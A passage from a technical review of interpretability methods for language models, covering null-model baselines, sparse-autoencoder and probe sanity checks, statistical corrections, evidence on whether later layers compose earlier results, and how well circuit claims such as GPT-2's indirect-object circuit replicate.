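A real trajectory has to differ from this null model in some way that matters. One check needs only the lengths of the states. If everything the later layers add is perpendicular to hₗ, then

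cos(hₗ, h_L) = ‖hₗ‖ / ‖h_L‖

If the measured cosine is above this ratio, later layers reinforced the direction of the early state. If it is below, they partly cancelled it. The speed of convergence can also be compared with that of the random sum. If each layer halved the remaining distance, 12.5% of the original distance would be left after three layers, compared with 87% in the 12-layer random sum.

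It also helps to measure progress toward something outside the model, such as the next word of a real text. A random sum converges on its own final state, but its readings don't get better at predicting that word. The rising accuracy in *Darkness Visible* therefore rules out a purely random network. It doesn't rule out a trained model in which each layer adds separate evidence without using what earlier layers added, because partial sums of a correct answer also tend to approach that answer.

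### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers can also run the whole analysis on a network that never learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

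- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding kept;
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of "wine" had nothing in common.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens fit the description. Researchers often treat a high score on this test as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

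In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the states of both versions about equally well. But the randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer networks.

The noise control suggests that random networks do so well because they still give every occurrence of "wine" the same starting vector. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to "wine", and a description of that feature is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that random layers preserve or sharpen it. Their toy models supported both possibilities but did not settle which matters more.

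One measure did separate trained from random networks. Let p(v) be the share of a feature's activation that falls on token v in the texts that activate it most. The entropy

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise, which means that their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

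Random networks don't reproduce this layerwise trend. The trend supports the modest claim that later features depend less on individual tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, because the noise control's features had high entropy at every layer and meant nothing. A feature has to respond to many different tokens and also be describable. Heap and colleagues caution that SAEs may still capture much more from trained models than from random ones, and that the usual average scores don't reveal it.

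Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they let training change each direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

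| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. SAEs can find the right features under favourable conditions, but good reconstruction doesn't show that they have found them.

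The partly random SAEs are also partly trained. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The version with fixed directions still learns when each feature should be active. The results therefore don't show that trained SAEs contain nothing real, but they weaken the evidence for feature lineages that match dictionaries by direction, because a dictionary can score well on standard tests even when its directions are largely arbitrary.

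### What a probe can learn without the model

As a small example of probing, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's token vectors at every layer. Several directions in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. The correlations were weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. But a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

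That probe may be picking up a real signal. A random network gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, and the average for a sentence roughly records which words it contained, so the probe can learn sentiment from the words even though the network computed nothing about it. A trained model should therefore be judged by how far its probe accuracy exceeds that of the random network. The paper reports that a formal version of this comparison removes some false discoveries in probing and makes other effects much smaller.

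In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label for every occurrence. "Wine" might always be in class 7 and "cheese" in class 2. Nothing about the language predicts these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined

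selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity could have achieved that accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that taking selectivity into account can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but considerably more selective on the second.

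Control tasks are harder to beat than shuffled labels. If a researcher shuffles the labels example by example, nothing the probe memorises will help on new examples, so its accuracy should fall to chance. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a model's unembedding develops during training, found that probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56% accuracy on two-option tasks. This rules out some flaws in the testing procedure, but it doesn't show that probes trained on the real labels learned more than a list of words, so He and colleagues also trained probes on the prompt tokens alone.

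### Hundreds of tests and one best layer

Testing 17 concepts at each layer of a 32-layer model takes 17 × 32 = 544 tests, and about 27 would pass at p < 0.05 by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00009. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

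Meeting a strict significance threshold requires many random networks, because the smallest possible p-value with B networks is 1/(B + 1). Twenty networks are enough to get below 0.05 in a single test, but meeting a Bonferroni threshold for 544 tests would require 10,879.

Picking the layer with the highest score also inflates that score, because the layer chosen tends to be one whose random error was positive. The position of the peak can be just as misleading, since noise gives even a flat curve a highest point.

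A researcher can avoid the inflated score by choosing the layer on half the examples and scoring it on the other half. Another solution is to compare the trained model's highest score over all layers with the highest score over all layers in each random network. This also corrects for the number of layers tested, because each random network gets as many chances as the trained model to produce a high score.

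### The Concept Allocation Zone

The work of James Henry, an independent researcher, shows that such checks can undermine claims about how concepts develop across layers. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) proposes that a model forms a concept over a range of layers. A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), adds that the concept's direction rotates within this range and then settles. Both papers appeared in May 2026, and in August Henry published second versions that withdrew many of the original claims.

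The method uses up to 250 pairs of passages per concept, such as one passage that conveys urgency and a similar one that doesn't. At each layer it measures

S(l) = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / r

where m₊ and m₋ are the average states for the two kinds of passage and r is the typical distance of a state from its own average. Henry plots S(l) against depth, cuts the curve at the low points between peaks and calls each piece a Concept Allocation Zone. Every layer belongs to some zone, and the method returns at least one zone for any curve. Finding a zone is therefore not evidence that a concept forms there, as Henry's definition of the term acknowledges.

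Before running the full analysis, Henry published seven predictions. Henry reported one as supported and another as partially supported in the first version of the paper, but confirms none in the second. One prediction was that concepts form in a similar order in different models. The first version found a median rank correlation of 0.473 with the average order, positive in all 26 models. A new analysis found 0.05, with 17 of 29 models positive (p = 0.54), and Henry could not fully reconstruct the method behind the original figure. Henry notes that the correlation rises to 0.43 if a concept's depth is taken from its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone, but keeps the lower result because the paper had already settled on the highest-scoring zone as its definition. A larger set of 17 concepts gave 0.404, so some common order may exist, but the evidence for it depends heavily on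 how depth is defined.

The rotation claim still holds in the second version. Across 493 model-concept pairs, the average cosine between the direction at the start of a zone and the direction at its end was 0.285. When Henry split the passages in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the rotation.

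But the random sum might explain this result. The difference m₊ − m₋ is a running sum over layers, so if each layer added an unrelated vector of equal length, the cosine between layers 1 and 12 would be √(1/12), or 0.29. In a 24-layer model with two equal zones, the cosine between a zone's first and last layers would average 0.51. If each layer's contribution were 8% longer than the one before, that average would fall to 0.29, almost exactly the observed value. The split-half test can't rule out this explanation, though measurements would be needed to show whether real contributions grow at this rate.

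The evidence for settling is even weaker. The average cosine between a zone's last direction and the direction one layer later was 0.906. But in 493 of 1,091 cases the zone ended at the model's last layer, so the calculation compared that layer with itself and gave 1. Without those cases the average is 0.828. When equal-sized updates in random directions are added together, the cosine between one layer and the next is higher than this at every step from the third layer on.

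Henry also tested whether the layer just after a zone, the handoff layer, is a particularly good place to find the concept. Henry removed the concept's direction at that layer and measured how much separation remained at the end of the network. The handoff layer did better than the peak layer in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But the handoff layer usually comes later, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept, so its depth alone could explain the advantage.

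The first version reported that handoff layers still did better by 32.5 percentage points after controlling for depth. That control was unfair because the method removed the direction at all of a concept's handoff layers, while the control removed it at only one layer, matched to the shallowest of them. When Henry gave both sides the same number of layers at similar depths, the handoff layers did better in 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.46).

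A further test compared the handoff layer with randomly placed windows of the same width in 13 models. The handoff layer did better in 169 of 221 combinations of model and concept (76%), but in three models it did better for only six of 17 concepts. The 221 results are not independent, because each model accounts for 17 of them and the successes are clustered, with four models accounting for 68, so the total is not the overwhelming evidence it would otherwise be. When each model is counted once, the handoff layer did better for most concepts in ten of 13 models, and a fair coin would match or beat that about 5% of the time. A rank test that also uses the size of each model's majority gives a p-value of about 0.01. Both figures treat related models as independent, although five of the 13 are Pythia models.

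The individual results are weaker. Only 41 of the 221 had p < 0.05, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Henry drew 30 or 50 windows per case, so no p-value could be lower than 0.02, and none could pass a Bonferroni correction for 17 concepts. A six-layer model has at most six different windows of a given width, which probably explains why Pythia-70M showed an advantage for all 17 concepts but had no significant results. The windows weren't matched for depth, so depth may account for part of this advantage too.

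Henry's check on peak selection gave a more favorable result. In eight models, the handoff layer beat the peak in 84.3% of cases when he chose and tested it on the same passages, and in 83.6% when he chose it on one half and tested it on the other, so overfitting doesn't explain the advantage. But the two halves gave the same layer in only 55% of cases, which doesn't fit the idea that each concept settles at a precise depth.

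The best-supported claim is about the directions, not the zones. Removing a concept's direction cut the final separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction, and had a larger effect than any of ten random directions in all 472 cases tested. Those cases exclude combinations where removing the direction had no effect or increased the separation. The measure is partly circular because S(l) depends on the difference between the two averages, which the edit removes, so only the part of the effect that lasts to the final layer is informative. In a pilot test on next-token predictions, removing a direction at its peak layer had no more effect than removing it at a matched control layer. The evidence supports a readable direction for each concept that later layers don't fully restore once it is removed, and probably a tendency for separation to have several peaks, but it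 doesn't support a special layer at which the concept is finished.

### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so researchers have to choose one that lacks the mechanism they are claiming.

| Null model | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random weights | The result comes from the input text and the architecture alone |
| Shuffled labels | The testing procedure produces good scores from nothing |
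| Control task | The probe memorised individual words |
| Matched random directions | Any edit of the same size would have the same effect |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The result appears before the model has learned the task |

Heap and colleagues found that random weights on the same scale as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's initial weights did. A researcher who compared the trained model only with its initial version might therefore credit training with an effect that comes from the scale of the weights.

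Random directions are often too weak a baseline. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of a vector's squared length, so removing it has almost no effect. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* divided the effect of removing a concept's direction by the effect of removing a random one, and treated the ratio as a measure of how precisely a model encodes the concept. Henry withdrew this interpretation after finding that doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio. A harder test would be to edit the direction for an unrelated concept by the same amount, which for champagne could be the direction for another country.

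Partly trained checkpoints can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding a trend. He and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at an early point in its training. Decoding its final state with the unembedding from that point favoured "is", but decoding the same state with the fully trained unembedding favoured "are". Pythia's unembedding reorganised between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. If a checkpoint from before then shows no logit-lens trend, the middle layers may already hold the information in a form that the early unembedding can't decode. Decoding the states with both unembeddings would help to show whether the information is missing or the early unembedding just can't decode it.

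A random network can't name the capital of anything, so beating one is weak evidence for a specific claim such as "France" leading to "Paris". A better control would be to give the same trained model prompts that mention champagne but ask for something unrelated to France, such as the gas in the bubbles. If "France" appears at the same layers and with the same strength there, the word "champagne" is enough to produce it, and its appearance before "Paris" doesn't show how the model finds a capital.

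## Whether later layers build on earlier results

A model can beat every null model without taking the steps that a layerwise story describes. The champagne story is true only if some layer takes "France" as an input and produces "Paris". Researchers call this composition, meaning that a later part of the network uses an earlier part's result to work out another. Studies that measure how strongly layers depend on each other over whole passages have found little composition in the second half of the network. But studies have found a good deal of it when they replace a single intermediate result and check how the answer changes.

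### How much layers depend on each other

The strongest case against composition comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most of their tests on just ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They first compared the size of what each layer writes with the size of the state it writes to:

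relative size = ‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

This ratio held up through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. It should decline somewhat, because the state grows as layers add to it. If the updates were unrelated random vectors of equal length, the ratio would be 1/√l, which falls from 0.18 after 30 layers to 0.14 after 50. But that decline is smooth, so growth alone doesn't explain the sharp drop.

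The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Random updates would point neither with nor against the existing state, but through much of the first half, layers added vectors that pointed partly against it, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. In the second half, the vectors pointed partly in the same direction as the state, strengthening what was already there.

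A small update can still matter to the layers above it, so they also skipped layers. Let Fₗ be everything that layer l adds in a normal run, and F̄ₗ what it adds when the researchers skip an earlier layer s. The effect of layer s on layer l is

‖Fₗ − F̄ₗ‖ / ‖Fₗ‖

This measure is 0 if layer l writes exactly what it wrote before, and 1 if the change is as large as the layer's normal output. The paper takes the largest value over all token positions and prompts, so that a layer needed only rarely would still show up.

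Skipping a layer in the second half changed the output of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but the second-half layers were about as important for the model's predictions. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Part of this is inevitable, since layer 60's output at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the last 20 layers.

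Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the prediction for the current token, with each layer working mostly independently. This fits poorly with composition and also with iterative inference, since a layer that corrects an estimate should write something different if the previous correction had not been made.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

If a model works through a problem in steps, problems with more steps should make more use of its later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score:

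d = Σₗ l·eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

where eₗ is the importance of layer l, measured by what happens at later tokens when they skip it. They compared difficulty levels in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and numbers of steps in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise in either.

They also replaced a token's state with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to see how long the model still needed that token. On a simple arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. Numbers needed only for the last step did not stay important any longer than the others. But the final token could have gathered all the numbers by the middle layers and then worked through the steps without needing the earlier tokens again, which this test would not detect.

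Finally, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Each layer of the small model best predicted layers at the same relative depth in the large one. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. That may be right, but the match is weak evidence about whether later layers build on earlier results, because two models that both computed the country first and the capital second would also match in this way. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

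Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 64-layer base model, updates switched from erasing to strengthening at layer 43 on everyday sentence completions, and at layer 46 on both school mathematics and much harder competition mathematics. In a version trained for long written reasoning, the switch came at layers 42, 42 and 46 on the same three tasks. The logit-lens measures were less reliable, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they are unstable. For one small reasoning model, the estimated depth on these tasks was 20, 1 and 24.

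### Replacing an intermediate result

In 2024, Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues studied questions with an unstated middle step. Zahedi and colleagues cite both studies as using lens readings to argue that models resolve such questions internally. In 2025, Anthropic researchers intervened on the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appeared to find the capital of the state containing Dallas through an internal representation of "Texas", and when the researchers replaced it with "California", the answer changed to "Sacramento".

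*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this test to more questions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" in the question about the animal that spins webs, Claude's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. They also tried 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap produced the answer the replacement implied in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

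Such an exchange could also work without composition. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so that swapping the countries also partly swaps the capitals, or the model might combine "Frenchness" with "capital city" without first finding a country. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda argues that intermediate swaps working better than answer swaps in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers is evidence against both explanations, although his Qwen replication did not show this advantage. If the model relied on a general "Frenchness", swapping countries and swapping capitals should work about equally well. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swaps also took effect a median of about 17% earlier than the answer swaps.

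The layer at which an edit starts to work is a poor guide to when the model takes the corresponding step. These swaps move the state in proportion to how strongly the words are present, so swapping capitals does little before the model has found a capital. A different kind of edit also gives a different order. Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token of Gemma-3-4B toward another capital by adding a vector along the capital's unembedding direction, as long as the state itself. This changed at least 90% of answers from layer 7 onward, because the added vector stayed in the residual stream until the output. By contrast, swapping the country worked best at layer 20. The comparison in Sonnet is still some evidence that "France" contained little of "Paris", because otherwise the capital swap would have had something to move in the middle layers.

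Another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples avoids the problem of related words. They told Claude that it had last chosen A, that the outcome had made it happy or sad, and that it should consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens showed words for the appropriate strategy at the end of the prompt, and swapping the two strategies flipped Claude's choice in both directions. "Switch" has no general connection with B and leads to it only when the last choice was A, so the later layers must have combined the strategy with the earlier choice. Nanda found this example particularly convincing and had no good alternative explanation.

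Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on how the J-lens defines its directions. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part along 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder, and swapped each part separately in 90 questions. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, almost the same rate as the original J-lens swaps. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, even though it was much larger. The check is only partly independent, because they still used the J-lens to split the direction.

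### Arithmetic in successive layers

In the arithmetic experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens readings at the last token, 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The experiment also includes a check that doesn't use the J-lens.

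To change 21 to another value v, they added the difference between two averages to the state at a single layer:

h′ = h + mean(h when the first result is v) − mean(h when it is 21)

If the later steps use the first result, replacing 21 with another value v should change the answer to 2v + 7. The edit shifted the answer that way at around 71% of depth and had no effect in much earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked at around 79% of depth, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Once the model has computed 42, changing 21 no longer affects the answer. Nanda thinks this agreement between two methods rules out many ways the result could be spurious, but he notes that sampling only some layers may make the steps look more separate than they are.

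In an even more specific test on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens directions to swap concepts in the same sum. Each swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction.

| Concept replaced | Replacement | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

Putting 63 into two different steps gave two different answers, each correct for the remaining operations. If 63 merely made one output more likely, both swaps would have pushed the model toward the same answer. This is some of the best evidence that later layers compute with a result from earlier ones.

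This evidence still comes from only one expression. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the J-lens directions seem to miss the first addition entirely. J-lens swaps of number words also failed in Gurnee and colleagues' other experiments, and Nanda failed to replicate the arithmetic results in Qwen.

### The right words in the wrong place

Even when a model composes, the readings can point to the wrong step. Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on questions about cities in the United States and found that the state was readable at the last token at a median of layer 23, and its capital at layer 27. This order makes it look as if the model finds "Texas" and then uses it to find "Austin".

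But swapping the state at the last token gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of cases. On the Dallas question, this swap made the model answer "California". Swapping the state at the city's own token gave the new capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The model was computing the capital from the "Texas" stored at "Dallas". The "Texas" at the last token was readable but contributed little to finding "Austin". The layerwise story is therefore right that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but wrong about which token it mainly reads the state from.

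The same edit at the city token succeeded in 98% of pairs on questions about other countries, which is surprising because the readings for those questions had suggested a memorised shortcut. Gemma can evidently work out the capital from the country. It is less clear whether it normally does so, because the edit added four times as much of the new country as it removed of the old one. A signal that strong could activate a route that the model doesn't need for familiar cities.

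### Looped models as a positive control

The weak effects Csordás and colleagues found in Llama could mean that their methods are bad at detecting composition. Testing the methods on a positive control, a case known to contain composition, would show whether they can detect it. Looped models such as Ouro are a natural candidate, because a layer that performs an operation on one pass can perform it again on the result during the next pass.

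Csordás and colleagues trained one such model, MoEUT, and an ordinary model on arithmetic problems. Both had 244 million parameters. Erasing the states of individual tokens showed that MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary model did, and the amount seemed to depend more on the problem. The ordinary model also used more depth for later steps. The erasure test can therefore detect deeper computation, which makes the negative result in Llama more informative. But the researchers based the comparison on four examples they inspected by eye, and both models were small and trained only on arithmetic.

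Accuracy also depended on what the models were trained to predict. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy was 63% when it was trained to predict only the answers, but 36% when it was also trained to predict the questions. The ordinary model's accuracy was 48% and 41%, respectively. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting unpredictable text may use up layers that could otherwise help compute the answer.

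Looping does not guarantee that a model refines anything. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines a looped model whose prediction loss was about 1.43 nats higher after one step than after eight. It attributes −2.8% of that gap, or essentially none of it, to additional passes through the same block. Most of the gap arose because stopping early left the state with unusual statistics that the output stage was not calibrated for, and because the second of the model's two distinct blocks never ran.

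This model was undertrained, and another model trained with varying numbers of steps behaved quite differently. A looped model is therefore a useful positive control only once researchers have shown that its later passes contribute to the answer. The same caution applies to Ouro. Its predictions were best after the number of passes used in its training, but some of that improvement may come from an output stage adjusted to that number.

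### Do the results conflict?

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because the solutions in GSM8K and MATH are written out step by step. A harder problem then needs a longer solution, but not necessarily more computation at each token. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing Claude's ten strongest J-lens directions harmed its performance on GSM8K much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its reasoning.

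Averages can also hide rare steps. Suppose that all 80 layers of a model are equally important, which gives a depth score of 40.5, and that a two-step question makes layer 60 twice as important. The score rises to only 40.7, which would be hard to detect with 20 examples per level. Most text may not need such steps. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens directions over a wide range of layers, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but its predictions on ordinary text changed far less.

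When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers, they took the largest effect instead of the average, which helps detect rare steps but not small ones. Their measure uses the total size of a change, counting every direction equally, so it could easily miss a small change that determines the answer. Such changes can be very small. Zahedi and colleagues replaced one country with another in Gemma's state by moving the state only 1% to 5% of its length, and the model gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases.

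The experiments also differ in whether they test when a model writes information or when it reads it. Skipping layer 60 at an earlier token removes only what that layer wrote. If "Texas" entered the residual stream at layer 10, layer 61 could still read it. In Gemma, copying the city token's state from another prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 of 34, so the last token was still reading from the city token well into the second half of the model. Late layers can build on early results even if they write nothing that later tokens use.

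In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems with stories about families. For example, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single word. Longer stories required combining up to ten relationships. In several of the larger models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens showed plausible answers a few layers earlier for easier stories. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also performed poorly, so there may have been no successful reasoning to observe.

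Curth and colleagues also replaced individual relationships in a story and patched in states from the original. When the chain of relationships was longer, models generally started combining information across tokens earlier and did so over more layers. This is some evidence that models adapt their use of depth to the problem, and the pattern was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task. It is weaker evidence that later layers build on earlier results, because longer stories also contain more text to combine, and the extra layers could combine it without using each other's results.

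The findings for Opus 4.5 and Llama still disagree about the later layers. In Opus 4.5, the steps from 21 to 42 to 49 all seem to happen at one token in the last 30% of the network, but Csordás and colleagues found that Llama's layers in that part of the network depended little on each other. The disagreement may come from differences between the models. Even among the models that Csordás and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 32B was unusual. Its early layers seemed to gather information independently, and a single layer around layer 40 then combined much of it.

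Researchers could decide between these explanations by applying both methods to the same open model and the same short arithmetic problems. For example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 requires three operations in a row, while (4 + 17) + 2 × 7 uses the same numbers and operators but needs only two stages, because the model can compute 21 and 14 at the same time. The test should include only problems that the model answers correctly without writing out any steps.

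The researchers would estimate a direction for each intermediate value from other expressions, then change 21 to v at one layer at a time. If later layers build on earlier results, the state should shift from 42 toward 2v a few layers later, and the answer should become 2v + 7. Skipping those few layers should remove 42 but leave 21, although self-repair could hide this effect. If Csordás and colleagues are right about the second half of the layers, changing 21 there should leave 42 unchanged. The researchers should also run these tests on a looped model that has been shown to need its later passes, because a negative result in Llama would mean little if the tests also failed in the looped model.

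## Whether circuit claims replicate

Replacing an intermediate result can show that later layers use it, but not which parts of the model write it, move it and read it. A circuit is a layer-by-layer account that names the component responsible for each step, and researchers can cut each connection between components. Claims about circuits are more specific than lens readings, so researchers can test them more strictly. How well these claims hold up helps indicate how far to trust less specific accounts.

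A circuit claim can fail in three ways:

- repeating the analysis, with other prompts or equally reasonable settings, produces a different circuit;
- the circuit stops behaving like the model on new inputs;
- the circuit is the right part of the model, but the explanation of what it does is wrong.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. They proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the remaining name.

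GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wang and colleagues sorted 26 heads into seven classes, which carry out the algorithm in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads record the same thing less directly, using information that previous-token heads left just after the first "John".
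2. At the final "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 collect this record from the second "John". They are called S-inhibition heads, because they steer the next group away from the subject, "John".
3. Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backward from the output. They replaced what each head sent along one route with what it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names, then measured how much the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank. They also tested what the heads in step 1 pass on. Giving those heads' outputs a false position for the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. The heads in step 1 therefore seem to pass on the name's position rather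 than the name itself. The test could easily have refuted this specific claim about an intermediate result.

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three different names. The full model scored "Mary" 3.56 points above "John" on average, and the circuit kept 87% of that lead, falling 0.46 points short. But when they removed all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads came within 0.1 points of the full model. A circuit can therefore closely match the model's score without including everything that matters.

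So they added a stricter requirement, called completeness. If M is the model, C the circuit and F the average lead of "Mary", then the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every group of heads K in the circuit. It was small when they chose K at random or removed one class of heads. But an automated search found groups for which the difference was as large as 3.09 points, and these groups usually mixed heads from several classes. The paper reports this failure openly. The circuit also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs above the first layer.

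### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87% also depends on how the researchers chose to remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to remove whole components or single connections, what to put in their place, and whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one. Seven earlier studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, all used different combinations of these choices. Miller and colleagues found that small, reasonable changes to these choices often gave the same circuit a very different score.

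Part of the reason is that each method requires the circuit to do something different. Replacing a head's output with its average over other sentences with names removes the information about which name to choose but keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting the output to zero removes both, so the circuit has to supply both.

Test results also depend on whether researchers isolate components or connections. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by keeping or removing whole heads, so a head they kept could still send information along connections outside the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this effect in circuits that copy repeated text. For each of five Pythia models, they took the connections common to all their circuits.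 Accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the models with only those connections active, and from 51% to 99% when the same components could send information anywhere. In the largest model, the more lenient test added 85 percentage points.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three pass-or-fail tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. The minimality test compares each connection in the circuit with randomly added connections that should be useless. If removing a connection from the circuit matters no more than removing one of the added ones, the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

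| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.01 points lower on every prompt would fail. With enough prompts, the independence test can detect even a weak relationship. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits discovered in real models are far from random. But they could remove 20% of the connections from two of these circuits with little effect, so the published versions were larger than necessary.

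### When both names appear twice

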